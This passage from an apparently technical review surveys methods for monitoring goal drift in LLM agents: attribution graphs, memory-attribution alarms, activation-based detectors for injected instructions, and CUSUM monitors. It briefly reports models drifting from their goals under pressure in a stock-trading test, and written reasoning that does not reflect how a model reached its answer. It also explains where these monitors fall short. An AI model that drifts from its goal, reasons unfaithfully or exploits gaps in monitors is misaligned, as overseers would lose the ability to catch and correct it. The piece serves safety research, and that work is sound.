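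### Attribution graphs

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs* in 2025 to show how features combine to produce an output. They replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features and, for a given prompt, keep the model's attention weights fixed, so that each feature's direct effect on another is its activation times a constant. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the constant is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the next feature. Tracing these contributions back from the output shows how the prompt affected it. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph runs through features for Texas before it reaches Austin.

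Unlike a persona vector's score, these numbers measure contribution, at least within the substitute model. The same features can also be tracked across prompts, so in principle the system prompt's contributions could be added up at every turn. But the graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to one piece of text and not another, which is much of the information needed to monitor goal drift. The 2025 work used the graphs to explain individual prompts, so it provides no evidence on whether they change before behavior does.

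### Tests against goal drift

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have run a change detector on a series of attributions and checked its alarms against goal drift, though several come close.

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use attribution to raise alarms about an agent's stored memories. They pause a recorded run before an action, neutralize one memory, and let the agent continue both with and without the change. If neutralizing the memory changes the action, stops an attack or a rule violation, or rescues the task, the memory counts as a cause. Replaying every run would be too slow in live use, so they train a second model to predict these results. The method measures a memory's contribution to what the agent does and can give a warning before the agent acts. But it targets misleading or malicious memories and judges each one separately, rather than looking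 for a gradual shift in what the agent relies on.

Other monitors use the model's internal state to detect malicious instructions. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes one that detects attention moving from the original instruction to an injected one, and another that compares activations before and after the model reads untrusted text. The paper treats drift without an attacker as a separate line of research. An injected instruction should be easier to detect than the gradual loss of a goal over 30 turns, because it enters at a specific point.

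*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM on live agents, but it charts measurements that can be observed from outside the model. It acknowledges that monitors with access to activations have predicted eventual failure from the first round, much earlier than observable behavior allows. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes drift tests on the reasoning that agents write down, but notes that this reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

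A direct test might not need new agent runs, because researchers can compute attributions afterwards from saved transcripts. The main obstacle is access, since the four models that drifted under pressure in the stock-trading test all belong to OpenAI or Anthropic. Outsiders can't see these models' activations or look up the probability of a chosen action after removing part of the context. They could instead remove one group from the context and sample the next action 100 times, which would estimate how often the action stays the same with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Doing this for four groups and the full context over 30 turns would take 15,000 samples per run.
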